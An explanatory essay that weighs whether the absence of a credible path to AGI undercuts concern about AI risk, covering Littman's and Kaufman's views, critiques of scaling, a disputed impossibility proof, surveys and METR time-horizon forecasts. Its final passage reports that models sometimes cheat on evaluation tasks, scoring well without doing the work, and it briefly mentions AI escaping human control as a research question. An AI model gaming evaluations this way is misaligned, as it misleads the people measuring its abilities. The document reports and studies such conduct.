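# Does the lack of a credible path to AGI undermine concern about advanced AI risk?

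## The argument from the missing path

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that would match or exceed people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Some researchers fear that such a system could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, and argue that work to prevent this should begin well before AGI exists. Others consider the worry premature, often on the grounds that nobody knows how to build AGI. In their view, the field has no credible path to AGI, meaning an account of how to get there that is specific enough for a well-informed sceptic to check its steps. The missing-path argument is that, because no such path exists, present concern about advanced AI is unwarranted.

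Much of the concern is about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The term AGI is less settled, and the definition chosen affects how distant AGI looks. In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a forecasting study for a research funder, Davidson defines AGI as one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost. A system that could do everything at ten times a person's wage would not qualify. *Thoughts on short timelines* argues against near-term AGI in the sense of a machine able to perform any intellectual task a human can, though its preferred definition is an economic one, in which autonomous machines contribute at least half of the global economy. The petition quoted in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence,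 AI expert says* uses a stronger term, superintelligence, for AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

These definitions concern a machine's results and, in Davidson's case, their price. None requires the machine to be human-like, in the sense of reaching those results through the kind of understanding people use.

### Littman, Wiedenbeck and Kaufman's map

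In July 2017 Jeff Kaufman set out to judge whether risk from AI smarter than humans deserved priority, and he interviewed researchers who disagreed about it. One was Michael Littman, a computer science professor at Brown University who works on reinforcement learning. Kaufman (2017), in *Conversation with Michael Littman*, reports that Littman expected machines as smart as humans to arrive eventually, though he was not certain. Littman thought they would probably take a long time, and that a great deal of technical and conceptual work lay between the systems of 2017 and AGI.

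Kaufman asked Littman about prosaic AGI, which is AGI built by extending and scaling present methods, with no new theory of intelligence. Littman did not think it was possible. Working with deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, had left him less impressed with it. He found that results he tried to replicate often depended on several parameters being in just the right range. He concluded that, with many breakthroughs still to come, nobody could work productively on reducing the risk yet.

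Littman applied this even to research he liked. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper he had skimmed, set out safety questions that researchers could study on existing systems. He thought that getting better at specifying what people care about was a great research problem, and he was working on it himself, but he saw no long-term safety value in it because nobody knew anything about what AGI would look like. He was harder on theoretical work. He said that people who worried about AI risk were making consistent deductions that nobody was testing against the world, and that work probably isn't progress if nobody can tell whether it is.

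In a follow-up email, Littman objected to extrapolating from "our cartoonish current understanding" of intelligence. Physicists can infer the structure of distant galaxies because they know how energy, gravity and temperature behave when more of them collects in one place. Littman thought it was a mistake to treat intelligence as that kind of quantity and to assume that more raw computation would produce more of it. This objection to the grounds for a forecast is a weaker claim than his view that prosaic AGI is impossible, because a forecast with poor grounds can still come true.

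Bryce Wiedenbeck, who taught AI at Swarthmore College, held a similar view. *Conversation with Bryce Wiedenbeck* (Kaufman, 2017) summarises it as the position that AGI is possible and could be a serious problem, but nobody can productively work on it now. Wiedenbeck thought methods based on utility functions were very unlikely to lead to AGI. Much of the research on learning from humans used these functions, which give numerical scores for how much an agent prefers each outcome. Economists use them because the mathematics is tractable, he said, but they describe real human behaviour badly. If AGI used deep learning at all, he expected it to solve particular problems within the system and not to be a critical component. Kaufman pressed him on why AGI would look so unlike existing systems, but they made no progress on the question. Wiedenbeck was left with a sense that deep questions about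 intelligence are still unanswered, and that the answers will lead to very different machines.

Four days before he published the conversation with Wiedenbeck, Kaufman (2017), in *Superintelligence Risk Project Update*, had already drawn a map of three camps:

- AGI is too far away for anyone to tell what it will be like, so nobody can make progress on its safety now. Kaufman thought most machine-learning researchers held this view.
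- AGI may come soon from systems similar to current ones, or it may come later but lessons from current systems will carry over. Researchers should therefore make current systems safer. He found this view especially common among people working on AGI.
- Safe AGI requires a solid theory of intelligence and decision-making, so researchers should build that theory first. He linked this view mainly to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group.

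The sizes of the camps are one person's impressions after a little over a week of work and are not based on a survey. The map is useful for showing how the camps reason. Littman's camp and MIRI's agree that people do not yet understand intelligence well enough to say how a safe AGI would work. Littman concludes that safety work has to wait, while MIRI concludes that researchers should work on gaining that understanding.

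Kaufman thought that Littman's camp and the camp that wants to make current systems safer disagree about whether AGI will look like what we have now. Dario Amodei, then a research scientist at OpenAI and a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, took the opposite side from Littman. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (Kaufman 2017), he calls for immediate work on complex goals and on transparency. He reasons that the danger is greatest if AGI needs only extensions of existing systems and a lot of scaling, because there would then be little time for safety work to catch up.

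Kaufman (2017) tried to quantify this difference in *Technical Distance to AGI*, guessing that most of his interviewees would accept two thresholds. If current systems had a 10% chance of leading to AGI within ten years, the questions in *Concrete Problems* would be very important for safety. If the chance were below 1%, they would only be interesting research. A week later, in *Superintelligence Risk Project Update II*, Kaufman (2017) said he had been wrong about the larger idea behind the thresholds, that people disagreed about working on AI risk mainly because they disagreed about how far off AGI was. This was consistent with his own map, where he had already placed some people who thought AGI was distant among those who wanted to start at once. Unlike Littman and Wiedenbeck, they expected today's safety work to transfer to later systems.

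AI systems have changed greatly since then. CBS News reported in September 2026 that AI agents were already operating autonomously and collaboratively. In Harvard Gazette's *I don’t know if this is going to turn out well* (2026), the Harvard physicist Michael Brenner describes spending five days on a language model's proof about the equations of fluid flow. He was not quite convinced that it was correct, but he was clear that it was progress. People still make the argument, although it was first about earlier systems. Interviewed by Scallan (2026) in *From teaching machines to teaching people*, Littman grants that training on proofs a computer can check has been effective, but he still holds that more data alone will not be enough.

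### The argument in steps

Littman was talking to an interviewer and did not set his view out as a formal argument. A version that covers the ground looks like this:

1. Nobody knows of a credible path to AGI.
2. Without a credible path, forecasts of dangerous AI are uninformed.
3. Serious harm from advanced AI requires AGI.
4. Uninformed forecasts do not warrant concern now.

Therefore, present concern about advanced AI is unwarranted.

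The claim that no credible path is known can mean that we know nothing about what AGI will look like, or that AGI is many breakthroughs away. Littman held both views, which are hard to reconcile, since anyone who counts the missing breakthroughs must have some idea of what they are. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* is a present-day version of the argument that makes the second claim more specific. It names six problems, including continual learning and data efficiency, but also says that the time needed to solve each one is hard to predict. A sceptic who claims that AGI is many breakthroughs away must give reasons for thinking so. Claiming only ignorance requires less justification, but it gives no grounds for assuring anyone that AGI is far off.

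In his email, Littman argues that without a credible path to AGI, forecasts about it are uninformed. He reasons that a forecast needs a theory of the thing being forecast, or at least a quantity whose behaviour people understand, and that we have neither for intelligence. The obvious point of dispute is whether measured trends can support a forecast without a theory.

The argument depends on the premise that serious harm requires AGI, which is easy to overlook because people on both sides often take it for granted. If the premise is false, a missing path to AGI would be little evidence about an AI that could do great damage while falling short of AGI, and people might be able to forecast that AI quite well. A commenter on an earlier interview, *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*, raised this objection, arguing that chess turned out not to need human-level intelligence and that destroying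 the world might not need it either.

The last premise is about what people ought to do when they lack good forecasts, so discoveries about AI alone could not settle it. It also assumes that concern must rest on a forecast, but someone might think that high stakes and deep ignorance are themselves a reason to investigate a danger. Kaufman (2017) ended up near this position in *Superintelligence Risk Project*, his final write-up. He judged AGI to be pretty far away in both time and technical work, and he was convinced neither that AI risk should have high priority nor that it shouldn't. He still thought it useful for some people to work on AI safety, mainly to build a field of researchers, and he mentioned the argument that forecasting is hard and that systems might go from weak to extremely capable with little warning.

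### Four conclusions that people run together

"Concern is unwarranted" is vague, and people who say it may have any of four claims in mind:

- The danger is improbable.
- Nobody can know how probable the danger is.
- Nobody can do useful work on the danger yet.
- Other problems should come first.

Littman is a good guide to the differences, because at various times he has defended most of them, and for different reasons.

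In an essay for Live Science, Littman (2015) argued that the danger is improbable and called the destruction or enslavement of humanity by superintelligent machines "purely science fiction". He disputed the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which a human-level program rapidly improves itself into something far beyond human. He cited the rising cost of making faster chips, physical limits on how quickly a transistor can work, and the large class of computational problems for which nobody has found a method that stays fast as the problems grow. He added that no computer can accurately simulate reality faster than reality itself. These claims could all be true even if somebody published a complete design for human-level AI tomorrow, so they don't depend on the lack of a path to AGI.

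Littman separates the likelihood of AGI from its danger even more sharply in the earlier Q&A. Its link to a Rutgers University homepage suggests that it dates from around 2012 or earlier, since he became a professor at Brown in 2012, according to *Man + Machine* (Baek, 2025). He put the chance of roughly human-level machine intelligence at 10% by 2050, 50% by 2062 and 90% by 2112. But he put the chance that badly done AI would cause human extinction at "epsilon", a mathematician's word for a vanishingly small quantity.

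Strictly speaking, the claim that nobody can know the probability conflicts with the claim that the danger is improbable, because someone who says that no number is justified cannot also say that the number is low. Littman's email is closer to the first claim, and so is the story behind his date of 2050, which he admitted in the comments was mostly a joke. Algorithms for a standard hard problem in logic take about *cⁿ* steps, where *n* is the number of variables, and researchers had steadily reduced *c* over the decades. Years earlier, Littman had fitted a straight line to the decline and found that it dropped below 1 in 2050. A value below 1 would mean that larger problems take less time than smaller ones, so the decline cannot stay linear until then. He said that he put little stake in predicting the future from such a graph.

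Littman concluded in 2017 that nobody could do useful work yet, and opponents tend to address this version of the argument. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, which rejects the argument, describes it as a proposal to react later because AGI is too far off for productive work today. Littman's conclusion is compatible with a high probability of disaster. People can also reach it for reasons other than AGI being far off. In the Q&A, Littman dismissed the project of making AI provably friendly as impossible, since not even humans are provably friendly to one another.

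As for priorities, Littman wrote in 2015 that nearer-term worries should play a central role, such as trading algorithms crashing the economy or power grids overreacting to fluctuations. In the Q&A he ranked high-energy physics experiments and biological agents above AI among the risks from science. His ranking does not seem to depend on the missing path either. When Kaufman asked him to suppose that prosaic AGI was possible, Littman found this hard to imagine, but thought he probably still wouldn't count loss of control among the most urgent problems. In Amii's *Why AI isn’t as scary as you think with Michael Littman* (2025), he argued that people are in charge and programs are only programs, a reason that would apply to any AI system, however well people understood it.

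The four-premise argument most directly supports the claim that nobody can know the probability. Reaching any of the other three conclusions requires a further premise about the odds, how research carries over to later systems, or what else the money could buy. Suppose an official puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at one in five, trusts that estimate, and knows of safety research worth funding. She may still spend her budget on pandemic preparedness because she expects each pound to save more lives there. She agrees with Littman that other problems come first but rejects the other three conclusions.

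## Deciding whether a credible path exists

The first premise of the missing-path argument is that nobody knows of a credible path to AGI. Whether it is true depends on how much a sceptic should be able to check before something counts as a path. People who argue about it use three standards, usually without saying which:

- A theory of intelligence, meaning an explanation of what intelligence is, from which engineers could work out what a machine needs in order to have it.
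- An engineering plan, meaning a list of the steps between today's systems and AGI, with a known way to carry out each one.
- An improving method, meaning a technique that keeps producing more capable systems for reasons its users only partly understand.

Littman had a theory in mind when he compared AGI with distant galaxies, and hardly anyone claims to have a theory of intelligence as good as the physics of galaxies. No engineering plan is widely accepted either. According to The Decoder, a panel of 24 experienced AI researchers found in 2025 that current systems struggle with long-term planning, cannot learn continuously, and lack the structured memory of past events that people have. An engineering plan would need a known way to fix each of these problems.

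AI developers have an improving method. They train large neural networks with more data and computing power, then test what the networks can do. In a panel report for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), the scientific society's then president, Francesca Rossi, describes a growing focus on behaviours that emerge from AI systems rather than on designed and validated properties.

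For comparison, farmers bred heavier cattle for centuries without knowing about genes. Somebody who had watched them succeed for decades had good reason to expect heavier cattle in the next decade, but much less reason to expect cattle many times the size. When a method is improving, a sceptic can check only the progress made so far.

The claim that there is no credible path to AGI is true if a path has to be a theory or a plan, but disputed if an improving method is enough. It supports the conclusion that AGI is far off only if it holds in the second, disputed sense, because engineers often build things before anyone can explain them.

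### Prosaic AGI

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, introduced the term "prosaic AGI" in a 2016 essay to describe AGI that needs no new theory of intelligence. Those who think it is possible believe that a method that keeps improving could be enough to reach AGI.

Christiano thought there was a more than 10% chance that people would build prosaic AGI. He knew of no convincing argument against it and thought recent history was evidence for it. Over the previous 30 years, learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power had done surprisingly well compared with approaches that required researchers to understand how to think. He guessed that someone who had to write down a concrete way for AGI to work in 1990 could easily have given 10% or 20% to the same group of methods.

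His account was concrete enough to criticise. Researchers in 2016 could already write code and say that it might reach superhuman performance, given enough computing power and a lot of adjustment. A sceptic can run code like that on a small scale, measure how its performance changes with more computing power, and argue about whether the trend will hold.

The claim is still hard to test, because people disagree about what counts as a new idea. The transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, the year after Christiano's essay. He could reasonably call it an improvement to existing methods, since it came with no new theory of intelligence, while a sceptic could reasonably call it one of the breakthroughs that Littman thought were missing. If somebody builds AGI after three more inventions of that size, both sides could claim to have been right. A bet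 on prosaic AGI would therefore need to specify the permitted methods in advance.

### The first-step fallacy

An old objection to relying on an improving method is that it may never reach its goal, just as someone walking up a hill keeps getting higher without ever reaching the sky. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, called such reliance the first-step fallacy, a phrase he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. In a 2012 article, Dreyfus argued that people who call an achievement a first step are assuming that the remaining steps exist.

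The early history of AI supported Dreyfus's skepticism. Programs of the 1950s and 1960s proved theorems and solved puzzles, and some of their makers predicted general intelligence within a generation, but the programs then failed at ordinary common sense. Dreyfus thought they were bound to fail because human skill depends on having a body and a practical sense of what matters in a situation, which no list of facts and rules could capture. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) quotes a newer version of the objection from the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who accept that AI is progressing quickly but ask whether it is progressing in the right direction.

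Dreyfus was right that progress alone does not show that AGI is coming. But his objection gives no reason to think that any particular method will fall short of AGI. A critic who claims that one will has to say what it cannot do. The objection was also stronger when each program did one job, because success at proving theorems was little evidence about translation. Developers now use broadly the same method to produce models that translate, write software and prove theorems, so an advance in the method is evidence about many tasks.

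### What critics think language models lack

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the news agency AFP in February 2025 that "just scaling up LLMs" (large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT) would not produce human-level AI, according to Fortune (2025). In a March 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he had listed four abilities that these models lack or have only in a primitive form: understanding the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning and planning. His 2025 claim is about scaling alone, but developers also train models by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers, and connect them to tools and external memory. Even if LeCun is right about scaling, one of these additions could supply what is missing.

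The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a fuller case in an October 2025 keynote at the Royal Society in London, which R&D World describes. He called language models deeply flawed imitators that often have trouble when a task differs from their training material. His examples included models that could not label the parts of an elephant or that drew five hands when the user asked for three. He blamed their design, because a language model predicts sequences, while Marcus thinks the mind has many parts that work in different ways. He recommends hybrid systems with specialised components. His favourite example of AI is AlphaFold 3, which only predicts the positions of atoms in biological molecules.

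Marcus also denied that the improvement would continue. Scaling laws relate a model's performance to the data and computing power that go into it. He argued that they are only observations, like Moore's law, and that Moore's law ran out. But the number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly every two years for decades before the pace slowed, and anyone who had dismissed the trend in 1975 for lack of a theory would have been wrong for a long time. Marcus cited two disappointing releases of 2025, Llama 4 and GPT-5, as evidence that scaling had already faded. Developers have since released considerably stronger models.

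Marcus has a notable ally in Richard Sutton, whose essay "The Bitter Lesson" argued that brute-force computing wins in the end. R&D World reports that Sutton has changed his mind about language models and publicly praised Marcus for his criticism. Sutton could still expect some other learning method to benefit from more computing power.

François Chollet created the ARC puzzles, which test how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) quotes his complaint that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". The article was published in October 2026, but Chollet made the remark in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that language models store and reapply a vast number of patterns for solving problems, and cannot work out a new solution when no stored pattern fits.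 AI systems' scores on the ARC puzzles have risen steeply since then, so his diagnosis may not fit the models of 2026.

All three critics favor another route. LeCun wants systems that learn to predict how the physical world behaves, Marcus wants hybrids, and Chollet wants to combine neural networks with a search for new programs. Chollet's complaint that OpenAI set back progress towards AGI also assumes there was progress to set back. These critics think the industry has chosen the wrong path, not that nobody has any idea where a path might be.

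Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that scaling will produce AGI but still worries about advanced AI. TechSpot reports his criticism of investment in scaling without comparable efforts to understand what is going on. He is also among the best-known people to warn about advanced AI, and he co-chaired the AAAI panel's chapter on ethics and safety. One of the chapter's research questions is what the early signs of AI systems escaping human control might be.

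### A claimed proof that learning cannot produce AGI

A list of weaknesses can go out of date when developers fix them. Van Rooij and colleagues claim to have a mathematical proof, which would be more lasting. They accept that human thinking is a form of computation, so a machine could do it in principle, but they argue that finding the right program by learning from data would take an impossibly long time.

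They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions and can draw examples of human behaviour at will. Each example pairs a situation *s*, written as a string of *n* zeros and ones, with a behaviour *b* that a person might show in it. The examples contain no errors and come from a distribution *D*, which gives the probability of each pair. Ingenia may use any learning method, including those not yet invented, to look for a program *A* no longer than a limit *K*.

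The bar for success is very low. Let *B* be the set of all possible behaviours and *Bₛ* the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation *s*. A program that picked behaviours at random would succeed with probability |*Bₛ*|/|*B*|. Ingenia's program has to satisfy

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *Bₛ*] ≥ |*Bₛ*|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here ε(*n*) is a margin that can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. If people might show 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours, a random guess is right 1% of the time, and the program only has to beat 1% by ε(*n*). The learning method can fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success does not shrink too fast either.

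Van Rooij and colleagues call this task AI-by-Learning. They compare it with a more artificial task called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which each example pairs a string with a single bit, 0 or 1. The task is to tell whether a short, fast program predicts the bit perfectly or no short program predicts it appreciably better than a coin toss, given a promise that one of the two is true. Shuichi Hirahara's 2022 work implies that no fast method can do this, under a standard assumption in computer science. A method is fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

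The proof then works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance problem and give its examples to that method, treating the strings as situations and the bits as behaviours.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh examples. Repeat the whole process many times and keep the program with the best score.
4. If a perfect program exists, at least one run will almost certainly have found something better than chance. If no short program beats a coin toss, even the best score will be close to one half.
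5. The best score therefore solves Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Hirahara's result rules that out, so no fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system engineers produce in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They don't regard today's impressive systems as counter-evidence, because they think these systems seem human only in lax tests and that rigorous tests would expose errors in an enormous number of situations.

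Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in the move from one task to the other. In the description of AI-by-Learning, *D* is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it is any distribution from which a fast program can draw examples. The examples in a Perfect-vs-Chance problem may have nothing to do with people, so a method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on them. The proof therefore shows only that no fast method can learn every distribution of this kind, a result computer scientists have known in roughly this form since the 1980s.

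Guerzhoy also shows that the same reasoning would rule out tasks that machines can already learn. The mathematics uses no facts about human behaviour, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs, and prove that no machine can feasibly learn to label them. Neural networks learned to do that in 2012. The reasoning would even rule out learning to separate dark images from bright ones.

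These tasks are feasible because their data have structure, and a learning method can have built-in tendencies that suit that structure. Convolutional networks, for example, suit images. Human behaviour has structure too, since a person's chess moves obey the rules of chess. Nobody has proved that a design suited to human behaviour in general exists or that none does.

A defender of the proof might reply that some human behaviour is unlearnable. A person can encrypt a message with a secret random key, and no method could learn to predict the result without seeing the key. Guerzhoy answers that this is not a natural or interesting thing to learn. To repair the proof, somebody would have to find unlearnable behaviour that matters and define "human-like" precisely enough to use in mathematics. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that learning human behaviour is feasible, and it may not be.

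His objection succeeds, and the proof gives no reason to think that AGI is out of reach. Even a repaired proof would cover less than it seems to, because it concerns only programs that do what people would do. It would not rule out, for example, a chess program that finds better moves than any person would.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, go further and argue that AGI is mathematically impossible. They hold that people are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture, and that no achievable model could cope with the open-ended environments in which people think and act. But people cope with these environments without a complete model of them, so Landgrebe and Smith need to show why a machine could not do the same. They also distrust rising benchmark scores, because test questions leak into training data and some tests are badly made, but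 this complaint could be correct even if AGI is possible.

### What researchers believe

In February and March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences. At some point in the interview, 75% said that humanity would eventually achieve AGI, which was only loosely defined. Another 22% thought it would never happen, and their most common reason was that they could not see AGI arising from current progress.

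That reason takes the missing-path argument furthest, inferring from the lack of a visible path that there will never be one. Of the thirty interviewees who said at some point that AGI would not happen, nine also estimated when it might. Four of the nine said more than 200 years, three said 50 to 200 years, and two said within 50 years. The interviews included arguments about AI risk, so some of these people may have been responding to the interviewer. Even so, their saying "never" is weak evidence about whether AGI is possible, because their opinions changed within a single conversation.

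The AAAI panel's survey is more recent and asked about present methods directly. Of those who answered, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Of the survey's 475 respondents, about 20% were students, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and 53% were in North America. People could skip topics, so the number who answered the AGI question may be much smaller. Only slightly more than 55% answered the questions on reasoning, for example.

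News reports tended to narrow the question. TechSpot says it was about adding computing power and data to current models, but "current AI approaches" covers more than language models, and respondents had to decide how much an approach could change and still count as current. A researcher who expected AGI within five years, from neural networks plus one new kind of memory, could have answered "very unlikely". The 76% is therefore strong evidence that researchers doubted scaling alone would lead to AGI, but we can't infer much from it about how far off they thought AGI was.

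Other answers suggest that some respondents had at least a rough idea of what was missing. Asked how much of a system with human-level reasoning would have to consist of symbolic techniques, 61.8% of those who answered estimated at least half. These techniques work with explicit facts and rules, and researchers have used them since the 1950s. The panel left open whether AGI-level reasoning needs breakthroughs beyond both language models and symbolic methods.

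The panel finished its work in spring 2025, so the survey records opinions about systems that developers have since replaced. The ethics chapter also gives a reason to be cautious about experts' foresight. Five years earlier, according to the chapter, most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea of guiding a leading system's behaviour with instructions in plain English.

### What the laboratories plan

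The companies building the largest systems are much more confident. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI gives March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. Fortune quotes Dario Amodei, by then head of Anthropic, as saying that AGI could come as early as 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in 2026 that he was "basically 70 to 80% there", according to R&D World.

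Brockman agrees with Marcus that current systems have jagged capability, meaning they are very good at some tasks but fail at others that people find easy. He expects AGI to be jagged too. He also describes AGI by the intellectual tasks people do on a computer, which makes it closer than it would be if it had to do nearly everything people can do. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, says AGI is already here, but he counts an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars as AGI. He puts the chance that 100,000 such agents could build a company like Nvidia at zero.

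These statements come from people with money at stake. Fortune notes that such predictions help justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing hardware and energy. But the laboratories see their unreleased systems before outsiders do, so their confidence is some evidence about how well the method is working.

A target date does not explain how to get from one step to the next, as an engineering plan would. OpenAI's target is unusual because the automated researcher it aims to build could itself look for the missing steps. Nobody can check in advance what it would find, but outsiders can check whether OpenAI has such a system by March 2028. Missing that date would be a reason to doubt the company's confidence in its method, but only weak evidence that the method cannot produce such a system.

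## Forecasting from the systems that exist now

The second premise of the missing-path argument is that forecasts of dangerous AI are uninformed without a credible path to AGI. Littman objected that forecasters have no theory of intelligence, but people often forecast well without a theory. A doctor with a growth chart can estimate how tall a six-year-old will be at ten without knowing which genes affect height. She needs a measurement that means the same thing every year and records of how other children grew. AI forecasters have no records of earlier systems that developed into AGI, and they dispute how consistent the meaning of their measurement is over time.

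### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) because benchmark scores were rising quickly and nobody was sure what they meant in practice. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model usually finishes much sooner.

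METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the group keeps its chart, explains the procedure:

1. METR assembles tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score automatically.
2. It pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses estimates.
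3. It runs an AI agent on each task six times.
4. It fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the task's length.

The curve is a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI. One way to write it is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the task length, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is one half. For an 80% chance of success, (*t*/*h*)^*β* has to equal 1/4, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if *β* is 1 and a sixteenth if *β* is 0.5.

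The curve smooths over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's first estimate. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From minutes to a working week

Most of the series below comes from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), by the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who took it from METR's chart.

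| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours | none |

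The estimates up to Opus 4.5 predate March 2026, when METR fixed a modelling mistake. The fix lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). METR's value for Mythos Preview is only a lower bound. When METR added the model to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

In November 2026 METR published new measurements using much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report from The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. This account is second-hand, but it fits the earlier series.

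The estimated growth rate of the horizon depends on where the trend line starts. METR's January figures give a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024.

A working month is about 167 hours, so going from a 16-hour time horizon to a one-month horizon takes log₂(167/16), or about 3.4 doublings. That would take ten months if the horizon doubles every 89 days, 14 months if it doubles every four months, and 24 months if it doubles every seven months. Counting from March 2026, when METR tested Mythos Preview, a model would reach a one-month horizon in about January 2027, May 2027 or March 2028.

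Astra's release allows a rough check of the four-month doubling rate. Going from 16 hours to a 40-hour week takes 1.3 doublings, or a little over five months at that rate. OpenAI began releasing Astra about six months after METR's test. But 16 hours was a lower bound, and METR changed the tasks in between, so the match may be partly luck.

The calculation assumes that growth stays exponential. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and it has seen no slowdown since. But growth that will eventually level off looks exponential at first. METR points out that small differences in early data can lead to wildly different estimates of the ceiling, so the series cannot show when growth will stop.

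Forecasters therefore look at what is driving the growth. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* expects a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because developers have been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and this boost will fade once such training takes up a sizable share of all their computing. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) drew a more bullish conclusion from the same kind of training. Most of the gains of 2025 had not needed larger training runs, which suggested to them that developers still had clever techniques to find. Neither argument needs a theory of intelligence. The first can already be tested, and if the 3.6-month figure is right, the slowdown had not arrived by November 2026.

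### How firm the numbers are

Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January set take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those, and the other 26 lengths are estimates. When a model solves most of the long tasks, METR has little evidence of where its ability ends, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy", and Timothy B. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 might have been a statistical artifact.

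The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR moved from its first task set to the January set, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, though the models themselves had not changed. Both revisions made progress look faster.

The estimated growth rate is more robust than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and to include attempts in which people failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off by as much as people differ from one another. Such an error would hardly affect the growth rate, because it would make every model's horizon too long or too short by the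 same proportion. The growth rate would change if METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data.

William Fithian's objection is to the scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), he recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that tasks get harder for AI at a steady rate as they get longer for people. He found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. About three of the four doublings between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fall in the easier range. The 89-day rate therefore looks suspect, since the models of early 2024 had horizons of only a few minutes. But the pace has not obviously dropped since then.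 The horizon rose from 5.3 hours for Opus 4.5 to a reported week for Astra, which is nearly three doublings in under ten months.

Cheating is harder to correct for. Models sometimes get a high score without doing the task, and METR's reviewers check suspicious attempts and rescore them. Suppose a model tries a task ten times, solves it four times, fails three times and cheats three times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure and 57% if reviewers exclude the attempts where it cheated. The horizon depends on where success crosses 50%, so for a model that cheats often, the scoring decision could change it a lot.

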